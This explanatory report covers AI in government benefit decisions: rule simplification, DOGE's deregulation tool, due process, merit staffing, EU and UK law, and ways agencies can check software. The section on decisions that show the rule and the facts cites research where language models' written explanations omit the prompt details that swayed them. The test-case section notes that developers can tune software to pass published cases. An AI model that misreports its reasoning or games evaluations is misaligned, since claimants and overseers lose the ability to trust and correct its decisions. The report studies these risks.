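In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order requiring agencies to review outdated rules, fees and reports. State law still requires an annual report on action against "subversive" teachers, a measure the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967. California is using the data to replace some paper reports with online dashboards. Stanford HAI does not give the number of repeals in any of the three states.

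The case for cutting reports is strong. In California, about 30 percent of the regular reports on the state's register may never have been filed. Reading everything that Maryland's agencies filed in fiscal 2023 would take between 3.5 and 14 weeks of full-time work, and the legislature is in session for 13 weeks. In 2023 San Francisco's planning department overstated evictions by 40 percent in a housing report, and nobody noticed.

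### The federal attempts

The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk unofficially led at first, built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to Schneier on Security, DOGE planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development was an early test. WIRED reported in April 2025 that DOGE had put a university student in charge of using AI to review the department's regulations. The software flagged places where the department might have gone beyond the law, and staff who disagreed had to justify their objections, which made agreeing easier. In an internal presentation reported by The Washington Post in July, DOGE claimed that decisions had been made on 1,083 sections of the regulations in under two weeks. A department employee told the newspaper that the tool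 had made several errors and sometimes misread the law.

If staff worked ten eight-hour days, they had to decide on one of the 1,083 sections about every four and a half minutes. One person couldn't read a section, its statute and the software's reasoning in that time, though a large team could have divided the work. An internal decision also doesn't repeal a section, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal publicly and consider comments first.

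The two projects also differed in how they chose what to cut. RegLab used its tool to find provisions that required a report, and left officials to decide which reports were worth keeping. Before anyone had reviewed the rules, DOGE already had a target of cutting half of them. Its main test was whether a statute still required a rule, though a rule can be useful even if no statute requires it.

Schneier on Security mentions similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, whose backers openly want deregulation. It contrasts them with Ireland's non-partisan revision of old statutes, which people did without AI.

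### Could 80 percent of the rules go?

Pahlka thinks the limit on using AI to cut rules is political. "It can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed," she said in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*. She added that nobody has really tested politicians' will to simplify unemployment insurance, because nobody has shown them what shorter rules would look like. She thinks the rules would need more than 20 pages but far fewer than 7,000. AI could help by drafting a version for politicians to debate.

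The programme's host, Jordan Schneider, guessed that about 80 percent of the rules could be cut before people reached "genuinely hard ideological trade-offs". He also suggested 75 percent, and 6,000 pages out of 7,000, so he plainly didn't mean these figures as measurements. Pahlka said she loved the number and that he might be right about how many rules were trivial, but that some people would defend even those.

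Maryland staff marked only about a fifth of their required reports for removal or merging, even though reports should be among the easiest rules to cut. Dropping one rarely takes a benefit away from anyone, and the staff who write them have good reason to want fewer. As a rough test, if the same share applied to the 7,119 pages of unemployment rules, about 5,700 would remain, compared with about 1,400 under Schneider's guess.

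The guess is more plausible for text than for rules, because much of the text may be repetition. California's housing department publishes one 163-page report that satisfies 24 separate legal requirements. Lawmakers could replace all 24 with one and lose no information. Merging such duplicates could make the law much shorter without lawmakers having to settle any disagreement about what it should do.

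Apart from the duplicates, it is harder to tell what is useless. One California report on jet fuel costs $2,251 a quarter and gets five downloads a year, or about $1,800 per download. That expense is hard to justify unless one of the five readers is a journalist or an analyst whose work reaches thousands of people. A Maryland forestry report that sounds just as dull helps the state qualify for federal money.

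Some rules are burdensome on purpose. Pahlka says the Medicaid work requirements are "deliberately designed to make the system operate poorly", and Schneider says the law's projected savings depended on that burden. Supporters would say the requirements encourage people to work. An AI that recommended removing the paperwork would be taking a side in that argument.

Other rules look obsolete but protect someone. Schneider gave fax mandates and handwritten signatures as examples of rules that everyone would drop. A rule that forces applicants to use a fax machine should go. But a rule that forces an office to accept faxes may help someone who can send a pay stub only from the machine at a clinic, and a handwritten signature can help someone prove that another person filed a claim in her name. Adding other ways to submit and sign documents would be safer than banning the old ones.

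Even a rule that nobody defends can survive. The Federal Reserve must report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, although the government stopped making them for circulation in 2012. The Fed has been asking Congress to drop the requirement ever since.

Cuts don't last by themselves, either. Congress abolished or merged 131 of its required reports in 1980, then added 575. Ho and colleagues propose a model law under which every new reporting requirement would expire after five years unless legislators renewed it. Automatic expiry suits reports but would be risky for benefit rules. If New Jersey's exception for part-time workers expired because the legislature was busy, people would lose benefits without anyone voting to take them away.

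### Simplifying the rules or applying them

Checking a rewrite of the rules is a big job, but checking every decision is much bigger. As many as 46 million Americans received unemployment payments during the pandemic. Checking the decisions in all those cases would take far more work than having three experts each spend an hour on every page of the rules, for all 53 versions of the programme.

| Task | Hours of work |
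|---|---|
| Checking a rewrite of 7,119 pages | 21,357 |
| Doing the same for all 53 versions | 1.1 million |
| Spending 30 minutes checking one claim for each of 46 million people | 23 million |

The second figure is probably too high because the versions share a lot of federal text. Checking the claims would still take about 20 times as long, and staff would have to start again with the next year's claims.

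But claims still need checking after a rewrite, although each check is easier. If simpler rules saved ten minutes per check, an agency would recover the 1.1 million hours spent on the rewrite after about 6.8 million checks. An agency that checked only one claim in a hundred would need 680 million claims to reach that number, so an agency that checks less has less reason of its own to simplify. Claimants would gain regardless, because they would spend less time on forms.

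A mistake in a rewrite would also affect everyone at once, so reviewers should apply the old and new rules to past claims and examine every case where the result changed. If a shorter availability rule cut off everyone who had only ever worked part time, their claims would be among those cases, and someone would have to decide whether lawmakers had meant to exclude them.

Using AI to apply the rules could help people simplify them. An agency with its rules in code could count how often each exception changed a payment, which is very hard with paper files. If an exception affected three people in ten years, lawmakers could ask whether those three needed it. AI could also free experienced staff from routine claims to help rewrite the rules.

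AI could just as easily remove the reason to cut the rules. Schneider suggested that people might hand their dealings with government to an AI assistant, "which cushions some of the pain". Pahlka says American government tends to act in a crisis. For example, she thinks the failed launch of healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, made the US Digital Service possible. If AI had cleared the pandemic backlog in a week, the New Jersey senators would have had much less reason to question their labor commissioner.

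Backlogs are a cruel way to get legislators' attention, though, and they haven't worked very well. The unemployment system collapsed publicly in 2020, and its rules are still in place. It would be hard to justify keeping people waiting in the hope that another collapse would get the rules changed. An agency can use AI on its current claims while its lawyers draft a shorter rule book, but it should set aside money and staff for the rewrite before the tool goes live. After that, fewer people will be complaining, and the company that sells the tool will have a reason to want the rules to stay complicated.

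## What the law requires of a decision

Agencies have to decide cases under long, accumulated rules until lawmakers shorten them, and the law limits how much of that work they can leave to software. Some of these limits make sense only if a person understands the decision, because someone has to give reasons and respond to the claimant's argument. An official can meet other limits by signing the decision.

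### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that this required New York City to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The city must give recipients notice of its reasons and let them speak and question witnesses against them. An impartial official must then decide based on the law and the evidence presented, and state the reasons for the decision.

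An official who doesn't understand the decision can't do this properly. If the Oklahoma mother argues that her sister's $200 is a loan, the official has to know that the benefit depended on that point, and be able to change the result if she is right. A language model can write fluent reasons for a result, but they may not be the reasons that produced it.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits and hold the hearing afterwards. To decide how much procedure a person is owed, it told judges to weigh three factors:

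1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much another safeguard would help
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

### The three factors in one refusal

Suppose the sister gives the Oklahoma family $1,200 a month instead of $200, again on a loose promise of repayment. Software reads the bank statements, labels the money a gift and recommends refusing SNAP, and a caseworker signs the refusal. If the money counts as a gift, the family's gross income is $4,210, $19 over the limit, so it gets nothing. If the money is a loan, the family should get $704 a month.

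The private interest is therefore $704 a month for feeding five people. SNAP depends on need, as welfare did in *Goldberg*. The Court gave Eldridge less protection partly because his benefit didn't depend on need. The state could reply that both cases involved people already receiving benefits, whereas this family is only applying. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants get the same protection, though several lower courts have given it to them.

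For the second factor, an obvious extra safeguard is to phone the mother before refusing. A 20-minute call costs $15 if a caseworker's time costs $45 an hour. The call would be worth making if more than one in 47 such refusals were wrong, even if the family could get a wrong refusal reversed after a month. An agency that hasn't measured its errors can't know whether its error rate is that high, which is why Ho and colleagues argue that due process requires testing before use.

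The third factor favours the family too. In the invented state with 5,000 informal family loans among its 100,000 cases, phoning all of those families would cost $75,000. The calls would also serve the government's interest in not paying ineligible people.

Judges don't do this arithmetic, and they would also consider the family's right to appeal. But an appeal is much less useful if the only reason given in the notice is "income over limit". If the notice reads "we counted $1,200 from your sister as income", the mother knows what to dispute. To write that, someone at the agency has to know that the $1,200 was counted.

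### What the courts have done

Due process claims in federal court did little for people whom Michigan's unemployment software had wrongly accused of fraud. Their claim survived an early attempt to dismiss it, but they couldn't sue as a group because their circumstances varied too much, which left four plaintiffs. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like Michigan's were inadequate. The court treated the software's finding of fraud as an internal step, since the four lost money only months or years later. But a state court ruled that the untested system violated the due process clause of Michigan's own constitution, according to Ho and colleagues.

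In both sets of cases, the judges focused on what the agency had told people. They said much less about how the agency should have designed or supervised the software, although a fault in that work affected thousands of claimants at once.

Missouri lost a due process case that didn't involve automation. The state refused people SNAP benefits for missing an interview that its understaffed offices had made almost impossible to get. One office had a queue out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. In 2024 a federal judge ordered monitoring of how quickly the state answered calls and offered interviews. Due process evidently doesn't favour people over machines as such, since Missouri's applicants were entitled to speak to a person and couldn't reach one.

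### Merit staffing

A separate US requirement, merit staffing, means that civil servants hired on merit must make certain benefit decisions. The Social Security Act of 1935 let states choose unemployment staff as they liked, and there were soon reports of payments arriving weeks late and jobs going to political supporters. In 1939 President Roosevelt complained of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel", and Congress changed the law that year. The aim was to get competent staff and keep them after elections, so the requirement wasn't written with decision-making software in mind.

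The federal labor department requires states to keep unemployment tasks for merit staff if the tasks are "inherently governmental". This test comes from federal contracting, and one commentator suggested that it is nearly impossible to define.

The department's guidance is inconsistent. In a letter to states in January 2021, it reserved four tasks for merit staff: advising claimants on eligibility, analysing facts to reach a determination, making the determination, and directly supervising the people who do any of these. It also banned automated findings of fraud or overpayment. The letter might even prohibit a tool that analyses the file for an official. But the department's 2012 handbook describes, without objection, states whose software decides some questions from the claimant's answers alone, including whether the claimant is available for work. The handbook's condition is that the facts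 "must lead to only one conclusion"; otherwise, an official must intervene.

The department applied the strict approach to New Jersey in 2021, when it made the state stop clearing mistaken answers automatically. The handbook's condition isn't easy to apply either. If a claimant says she can't start full-time work, only one conclusion seems possible, unless the software accounts for the state's exception for part-time workers.

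In SNAP, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify them for benefits. A study for the federal government took this to mean that a merit worker must make "the final decision on every case", although the regulation doesn't use those words. On that reading, a bot can organise and edit the information to "stage the case" for a worker, who then decides. The regulation doesn't specify how closely the worker must review the case.

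Ho and colleagues discuss federal guidance on advanced automation in SNAP, the most recent of which, from February 2025, contains little about merit staffing. It relies on a rule requiring states to report major changes, such as a substantial increase in the use of automated systems for work that merit staff used to do. A change that affects less than 5 percent of applicants or recipients doesn't count as major, so in a state with 100,000 cases, new software could handle 4,999 without meeting the threshold.

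Ho and colleagues read this rule as a duty to report, not to ask permission, though the government has also granted waivers for bots that stage cases. In a letter about Michigan's SNAP tool, the ACLU of Michigan reads the guidance more strictly, as requiring advance approval. A state that wants to stay within the law would be safer asking for approval first.

### When software becomes a rule

Software can limit an official's choices even when the official makes every decision. The Social Security Administration judges disability claims by a five-step test set out in regulation. From 2009, its examiners recorded their analysis in the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which took them through the steps on screens with required fields. The tool then produced the written explanation that judges would read if the claimant appealed.

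Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that a tool that examiners must use can act as a rule the public never saw. If the tool's screens leave no room for a lawful argument, examiners will stop making that argument. A judge reading the explanation of a decision would see only that the argument was missing, and would probably assume the examiner had considered it and found it irrelevant.

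His main example involves the medical-vocational guidelines, which the agency published in 1979. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024), they are meant to make decisions at the fifth step more consistent. An examiner can either let a guideline direct the decision, which settles the case, or use it as a framework for judgement. Talbert reports that the agency configured version 9.0 of eCAT to stop examiners from inadvertently letting one guideline, rule 204.00, direct a decision. The agency did not change the regulation itself, and it announced the software change in Administrative Message 14056. Talbert gives no date, but the message number suggests 2014.

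This example is weaker than it appears, because the software may only have enforced an existing policy. The contents page of the Social Security Administration's *Medical-Vocational Guidelines* lists a section on using rule 204.00 "as a framework", but that section was last updated in 2024, and the policy could have been different ten years earlier.

Talbert's second example is stronger, as he acknowledges. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has software that recommends whether to detain or release people. When the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, releases fell by half, according to a study he cites. That change took away an outcome, whereas the eCAT change affected only one way of reaching an outcome.

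Talbert also writes as if eCAT were still in use. According to a September 2024 archive note on the Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, eCAT no longer existed and its replacement, DCPS, was "completely rolled out". The argument doesn't depend on eCAT, though, because DCPS also determines where examiners put their reasoning. Under the older instructions, examiners had to explain their conclusions about a claimant's mental capacity for work in a particular section of a form. In 2019 the agency told DCPS users that they could put this explanation in a text box marked optional, which a busy examiner could easily leave empty.

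The agency still uses internal messages to change how software handles claims. In December 2025 it issued instructions for "Technology Assisted Adjudication" of online claims for Medicare alone, with technicians deciding the claims that the tool couldn't process. By May 2026 it had replaced them twice. The second version, the Social Security Administration's *Technology Assisted Adjudication (TAA) for Standard Medicare-Only Internet Claims (iClaims)*, noted the removal of "Remarks" from the online claim. "Remarks" was presumably the space where applicants could explain something the form hadn't asked about.

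A tool that structures an official's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the official follows every rule. In *SSA Still Not Using eCAT Properly* (2014), a claimants' representative complained that examiners repeatedly ignored a policy of asking a claimant's own doctor to carry out any extra examination. That is one representative's experience, but a completed field doesn't prove that the official followed the rule behind it.

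### Should the public get a say in software changes?

Before adopting a binding rule, US agencies usually have to publish a draft and invite comments. Internal procedures are exempt, and an agency would naturally describe its software as procedure. Talbert counters that courts look at whether something binds officials in practice. He would require the draft-and-comment process only if officials must use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, its design limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and that design shapes the record that courts review. Even then, the process would cover only changes that substantially affect the available reasoning or the results.

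Public comment could catch mistakes that staff miss. Disability lawyers would probably have noticed quickly if a new screen left out an argument they often made, and they could have objected before the screen affected anyone.

One objection to rulemaking is that it would keep agencies from changing the software quickly. Federal rules take about four years on average, while the Medicare instructions went through three versions in less than five months. An agency that finds its software counting loans as gifts shouldn't have to keep underpaying people while it collects comments on the correction. Staff might also avoid improving a system if every improvement could be challenged in court.

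Talbert's conditions answer much of this objection because they exclude minor changes to screens and workflow, but they don't settle who decides whether a change is minor. The agency could say that blocking rule 204.00 only prevented mistakes, while a claimant's lawyer could say it removed a lawful argument. Talbert also wants agencies to disclose how their systems order the steps of a decision and restrict officials' choices. If agencies did this whenever they changed a system, outsiders could at least dispute at the time whether the change was minor, without delaying urgent corrections.

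### US rules written for AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, which can include access to benefits. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place. They must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency can waive a requirement if it documents why. The guidance covers the Social Security Administration but not the state offices that run SNAP and unemployment insurance.

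New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024, went further on paper. It barred state agencies from using automated decision systems for public assistance without "meaningful human review". The reviewer had to understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change its decision. The Act also barred agencies from using AI to displace public employees or take over their existing duties. That protects jobs and might keep experienced caseworkers in the office, but it doesn't ensure that they have time to check the system's decisions. Legislators amended the Act in early 2025, so an agency shouldn't rely on the version signed in 2024.

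### Europe and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A government can still authorise such decisions by law if it protects people's rights. As Green noted of similar policies, an agency could try to get round the word "solely" by having a person click to approve the automated result.

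The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office where caseworkers nearly always follow the software's recommendation. The recommendation may then count as the decision, even though a caseworker signs it. But the case involved two separate companies, so a court might treat a tool used within a single agency differently.

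The EU's AI Act is more explicit about what the person must be able to do. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design such a system so that people can understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The agency using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But a tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from these duties, as long as it doesn't profile people. An assistant that looks up rules for caseworkers might therefore not be covered.

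The duties for benefit systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The UK has moved towards allowing more automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so a token click of approval doesn't count as human involvement. The Act permits most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The agency must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a person to intervene. For many decisions, then, a person can check the result afterwards, and only if someone affected asks.

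### A signature after ninety seconds

The practical difference between these rules is clearest when a caseworker has ninety seconds to look at the software's recommendation to refuse the Oklahoma family and signs it without opening the file.

| Rule | Would the signature be enough? |
|---|---|
| US due process | Possibly, if the family gets clear reasons and a fair hearing |
| Merit staffing in SNAP | Probably, because a merit worker made the final decision |
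| Merit staffing in unemployment insurance (for a similar claim) | Doubtful under the 2021 letter, because merit staff must also analyse the facts |
| US guidance on high-impact AI | No, where it applies, because oversight must suit the risk |
| New York's Act as signed in 2024 | No, because the review must be meaningful |
| EU data protection law | Probably not after SCHUFA, unless national law authorises automated decisions |
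| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, because the overseer must have the competence and support to do the job |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not as meaningful involvement, but the agency could often automate the decision and offer a review later |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. To prove that nobody really looked at her case, the mother would need to know how long the file was open and how often that caseworker disagreed with the software, and only the agency has those records.

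## What would keep people able to check

An agency can examine those records itself. If a caseworker who used to change one recommendation in ten now changes none, either the software has improved or she has stopped reading the files. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, whose report comes partly from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, want senior staff to investigate whenever the rate at which caseworkers overrule the software suddenly drops. Senior staff can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right, so someone has to go back through her cases, knowing which facts and rules the software used.

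### Decisions that show the rule and the facts

The notice to the Oklahoma mother could read, "We counted $200 a month from your sister as income. We did not treat it as a loan because you have no date for repaying it." It would then cite the paragraph of the regulation. A notice like this mostly helps people catch wrong facts, because the mother knows things about her family that nobody at the agency does. If her sister stopped paying in June, she can say so. Producing the notice takes little extra work once the software records the facts it uses. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want caseworkers to see the original documents, since the software's summary may already contain the mistake.

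The notice can still leave out an exception that nobody considered. A language model's written explanation also doesn't prove how the model decided. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which details of the prompt swayed models' answers but never appeared in their explanations.

A reviewer can avoid this problem by ignoring the explanation and recalculating the benefit from the listed facts and the cited rule. If the result isn't $614, the decision is wrong. Recalculating doesn't help when the rules support two results, because a model could treat similar families differently and each decision would still look correct on its own.

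### Public test cases

An agency with its rules in code can publish the code along with a set of tests, each made up of an invented family and the right answer for it. Medicaid's new work requirement would suit this kind of testing. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Could Help to Implement Health Policy*, many adults will need at least 80 hours a month of work or community activity from 1 January, unless they are exempt. The tests should include someone with 79 hours, someone with 80, and someone with 79 who has an exemption. Staff can run every test again after each update, and a legal aid lawyer can add a case the agency missed.

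Running the tests takes almost no effort, but someone has to work out the right answers. The invented programme has 940 exceptions, so testing one family just inside each exception and one just outside would take 1,880 cases. At 15 minutes a case, that is about twelve weeks' work for one person. Testing all 441,330 pairs of exceptions would take that person more than 50 years, so the agency would have to choose the pairs most likely to apply to the same family.

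Publishing the answers also forces the agency to settle questions such as whether money given on a loose promise to repay counts as a loan. But developers can tune their software to pass the published cases, so the agency should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. The invented families in test cases tend to have tidy facts. Software that calculates correctly from "loan: $200" may still misread a bank statement, so some tests should start from raw documents.

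### Deciding cases again

Invented cases cover only the situations that someone imagined. To find out how often real decisions are wrong, an agency can give a random sample of cases to a second caseworker, who decides each one from the original documents without seeing the software's result or the first decision. Hiding the software's result matters because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's answer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 study in which people were less swayed by an algorithm's wrong advice if they had already reached their own judgement.

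Having a second caseworker decide the case from scratch catches mistakes by both the software and the person who approved its answer, but it takes as much work as deciding the case without the software. If the software and the second caseworker each made mistakes in 5 percent of cases, for unrelated reasons, they would disagree in nearly 10 percent. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, so someone who knows the rules well has to settle it. Even then, everyone may have misread the rules in the same way, or the file may lack the fact that matters, such as what the sisters agreed, which no bank statement records.

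The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose about 10 percent of decisions are wrong, and the agency wants to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The usual formula is:

```
cases = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² = 864.4
```

That rounds up to 865 cases. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, so about 95 out of 100 such samples would give an estimate within two percentage points of the truth. At half an hour per case, one person would need about eleven weeks to check them all.

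| What the agency wants to know | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| The error rate, within two points | 865 |
| The error rate, within one point | 3,458 |
| Separate error rates for approvals and refusals, each within two points | 1,730 |
| Whether the software ever misapplies a rule that affects one case in 10,000 | About 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such case |

A sample of 865 cases would contain, on average, 0.09 cases involving that last rule, so the agency would have about one chance in twelve of seeing any. It would do much better to search its records for the cases the rule affects. A state with 100,000 cases should have about ten, and a caseworker could check them all in five hours. The search works only if the file includes the fact that triggers the rule. If the application form never asked about it, the agency has to invent cases to check.

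Rare rules matter more than their individual effects suggest because there are so many of them. If 500 rules each affected one case in 10,000, with no overlap, together they would affect 5 percent of the caseload. The sample of 865 would include about 43 of those cases. If the software handled exceptions badly, that would be enough to suggest a problem, but probably not enough to show which exceptions it got wrong.

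### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues argue that this kind of measurement is a legal duty, because *Mathews* requires weighing the risk of a wrong decision, which nobody can do without knowing the error rate. Appeals are no substitute for measurement, because they correct one decision at a time while a software fault can affect thousands. Ho and colleagues add that adopting AI without any evaluation is probably "arbitrary and capricious", a standard US courts use to strike down agency actions that ignore an important part of a problem.

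Ho and colleagues admit that no existing law spells out such a duty, and courts have been reluctant to order agencies to carry out studies. Their argument is therefore a proposal about how to read the law. It goes too far in its reading of the federal handbook for unemployment insurance, which lets software decide a question when the facts "must lead to only one conclusion". Ho and colleagues would treat that condition as met if tests showed that AI-assisted decisions were more accurate overall, for example with a 15 percent error rate against 25 percent for staff working alone. But the condition concerns the facts of one person's claim, and with a 15 percent error rate, about one claim in seven should have had a different result.

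Their practical case is stronger, because the US tax agency, the IRS, has measured the accuracy of its telephone advice for decades. It began answering taxpayers' questions by phone in 1974, and in 1978 Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office, to check the service. In a small sample, 87 percent of the answers were correct, but the figure was only 79 percent for harder questions that went to specialists. The auditors kept testing over the next decade, despite repeated IRS objections to their methods. In 1988 the IRS set up its own programme of test calls, and the following year the auditors confirmed that it was reliable.

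By then the IRS was trying out an "expert system" that led telephone staff through the questions to ask callers. In early results, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, but the auditors then pointed out that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff had used the system properly, "or at all". The White House budget office refused to keep paying for the experiment until the IRS had tested the system further. State agencies have announced several AI successes on weaker evidence than the IRS had.

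The IRS now reports higher accuracy than in 1978, but the questions and methods have changed too much to credit the testing with the improvement. The IRS has still shown that a large, busy agency can keep measuring itself for 35 years. Benefit decisions are harder to grade than answers to tax questions because the facts are often in dispute. Accuracy also helps only the people who get an answer. In 2021, researchers made 2,000 test calls to government offices, and fewer than 40 percent of those to unemployment agencies reached a person.

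### Testing the people who check

An agency can test its caseworkers in much the same way, by slipping wrong recommendations into their queue and counting how many they correct. The trial with Los Angeles caseworkers did this in a survey, and most of them accepted the wrong suggestions. In a working office, the planted errors should involve invented families or copies of closed cases, so nobody loses money when a caseworker misses one.

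Planting errors in the cases that caseworkers review gives an agency some idea of how reliably they catch mistakes before signing. Suppose ten caseworkers each receive 20 planted errors a year and together catch 120 of the 200. If the software gets 5,000 real cases wrong and they catch the same share, 2,000 mistakes still get through.

The result is much less precise for any one person. A caseworker who catches 12 out of 20 planted errors might, over the long run, catch anything from 36 to 81 percent, so managers shouldn't use the score to discipline her. Planting errors also takes time, because someone has to write believable ones. Staff may learn to recognise them and check everything else less carefully. And the agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about.

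Caseworkers also need to decide some cases without the software, or they may lose the knowledge that checking requires. In a state with 100,000 cases a year, deciding 5 percent of them unaided would add about 1,670 hours of work if each took 20 minutes longer, which is less than one full-time job. The agency should choose these cases at random, since a manager under pressure would otherwise assign the easy ones.

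If the software is more accurate than the staff, families in the unaided group will get worse decisions. The agency can avoid most of this harm by running the software after the caseworker has decided and looking into any difference before sending the notice. This also lets the agency compare the software and the caseworkers fairly. Nobody seems to have measured how many unaided cases a person needs to stay competent, so 5 percent is only a guess.

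### Appeals

Appeals can catch mistakes that nobody at the agency thought to look for, because the claimant chooses what to dispute. But appeals also put much of the burden on the claimant, who usually has no lawyer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that hearing officers often defer to the software. In some programmes officers can't easily overrule it, because its score has replaced the standards they used to apply. Arkansas's formula cut one woman's care by 24 hours a week. A hearing officer who wanted to restore those hours would have needed some other basis for deciding how much care she required.

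For an appeal to be independent, the hearing officer should start from the original documents and have a legal standard to apply that doesn't mention the software's output. Assigning the appeal to an official from another department isn't enough.

When an appeal succeeds, the agency should also look for other cases with the same error. If the mother proves that the software wrongly treated her sister's loan as a gift, staff can search for every family with a similar payment and correct any decisions with the same mistake. Otherwise the error can continue to affect other families. Robodebt continued for two years after a tribunal member began ruling against its method, because the agency running it applied each ruling only to the case it was made in.

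### A right to switch it off

Checking is of little use if the agency can't stop using software that fails. A right to switch the software off is usable only if the agency keeps enough staff to do the work without it, which is expensive. If software does the work of 17 people and the agency has kept three of them, turning it off would leave 14 people's work undone. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to be able to return quickly to a process run only by people, and to be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack the staff to oversee it long term. They accept that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings.

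They also suggest that agencies consider approving claims by default when they can't review the software's decisions in time. That would protect families from delays they didn't cause. In SNAP, however, it would raise the payment error rate, and some families might later have to repay the money. A state would therefore be reluctant to do it without a federal promise to overlook those errors.

A complete shutdown is often unnecessary. If the fault affects only informal loans, the agency can send those cases to people and let the software handle the rest. It can also return to an earlier version, and federal guidance from April 2025 encourages agencies to require vendors to do this when an update performs badly. Someone should decide in advance which results would trigger a shutdown, because once a problem appears, managers will have a backlog that gives them a reason to hope the problem goes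 away without one.

Most of these measures depend on the contract. The agency needs the right to see the rules in the software, along with logs of the facts, documents and software version behind each decision. It also needs the right to run its own tests, publish the results and take its data to another supplier. Ho and colleagues also suggest small trial contracts, in which vendors have to beat the agency's existing accuracy before they can win a larger one. They would also require refunds if the product later does much worse than it did in testing. Some vendors will charge more or decline to bid under these terms.

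A contract can also require an evaluation that reveals little. California requires departments to complete a form after computer services contracts above $500,000, with yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, stayed within budget and met the contract's other requirements.

Access to the logs won't help if nobody can read them. Pahlka worked with California's unemployment department in 2020 and learned that a handful of its 5,000 staff understood individual parts of its computer systems, but nobody understood how the parts fitted together. An agency in that position needs at least one technical expert who doesn't work for the vendor.

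### Starting with easier tasks

The amount of checking should depend on what the software does. Ho and colleagues would use basic accuracy tests and occasional spot checks for a tool that reads scanned documents. Software that decides claims by itself would need field trials, continuous monitoring and regular human review.

Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy apply a similar idea to Medicaid, where states must soon check many people's eligibility at least twice a year. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of their plan, states should first use AI for objective questions with reliable data, such as a county's unemployment rate or whether someone is enrolled in Medicare Part B. AI can also read pay stubs and doctors' notes if it sends uncertain cases to staff, but Mello and Nagireddy consider it riskier to use AI for the medical frailty exemption. They want monthly figures on errors,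 appeals and people who lose coverage for procedural reasons, which would let a state notice problems before using AI for harder tasks.

The plan sensibly puts the easy tasks first, but states should also rank tasks by how much harm a mistake would do. Matching names across two databases requires little judgement, yet a false match could end someone's coverage. The work requirement takes effect in less than three months, which will make a gradual start difficult.

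Sending uncertain cases to staff can also use up most of the time that AI saves. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested tools that look for urgent medical problems in messages from Medicaid patients. No tool or combination met the study's standard for working alone, which was to correctly sort at least 80 percent of the hazardous messages and at least 80 percent of the harmless ones. Sending every message flagged by two or more tools to a clinician worked much better, missing only five hazards per 1,000 messages, but the clinician would have had to read 878 of the 1,000. Medical triage differs from benefit work, but a state could easily have the same problem with medical exemptions.

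### When safeguards become barriers

A serious objection to these safeguards is that the cascade of rigidity can turn a sensible list of options into a compulsory checklist. An agency could then spend years documenting safeguards for a tool that adds up wages.

Pahlka gives the example of the Postal Service, which has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, seemed to require the Postal Service to let people appeal the machine's reading of an envelope or opt out of it. The order also called for studies of how AI affected different groups. When agencies had to plan similar studies under an earlier order, 21 out of 25 reported serious problems with their data, largely because of older privacy and paperwork rules that were themselves meant as safeguards.

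She proposes building up agencies' abilities. She compares the current approach to obsessing over car safety features while neglecting to teach anyone to drive. Agencies need more people who understand both the programme and the technology, and legislators should ask them which constraints to remove before adding new ones.

Agencies with competent staff still need checks, though a rule can't make an incompetent agency competent. Australian government lawyers understood the problem with Robodebt before it began, and the government went ahead anyway. A published error rate would have been harder to ignore than internal advice.

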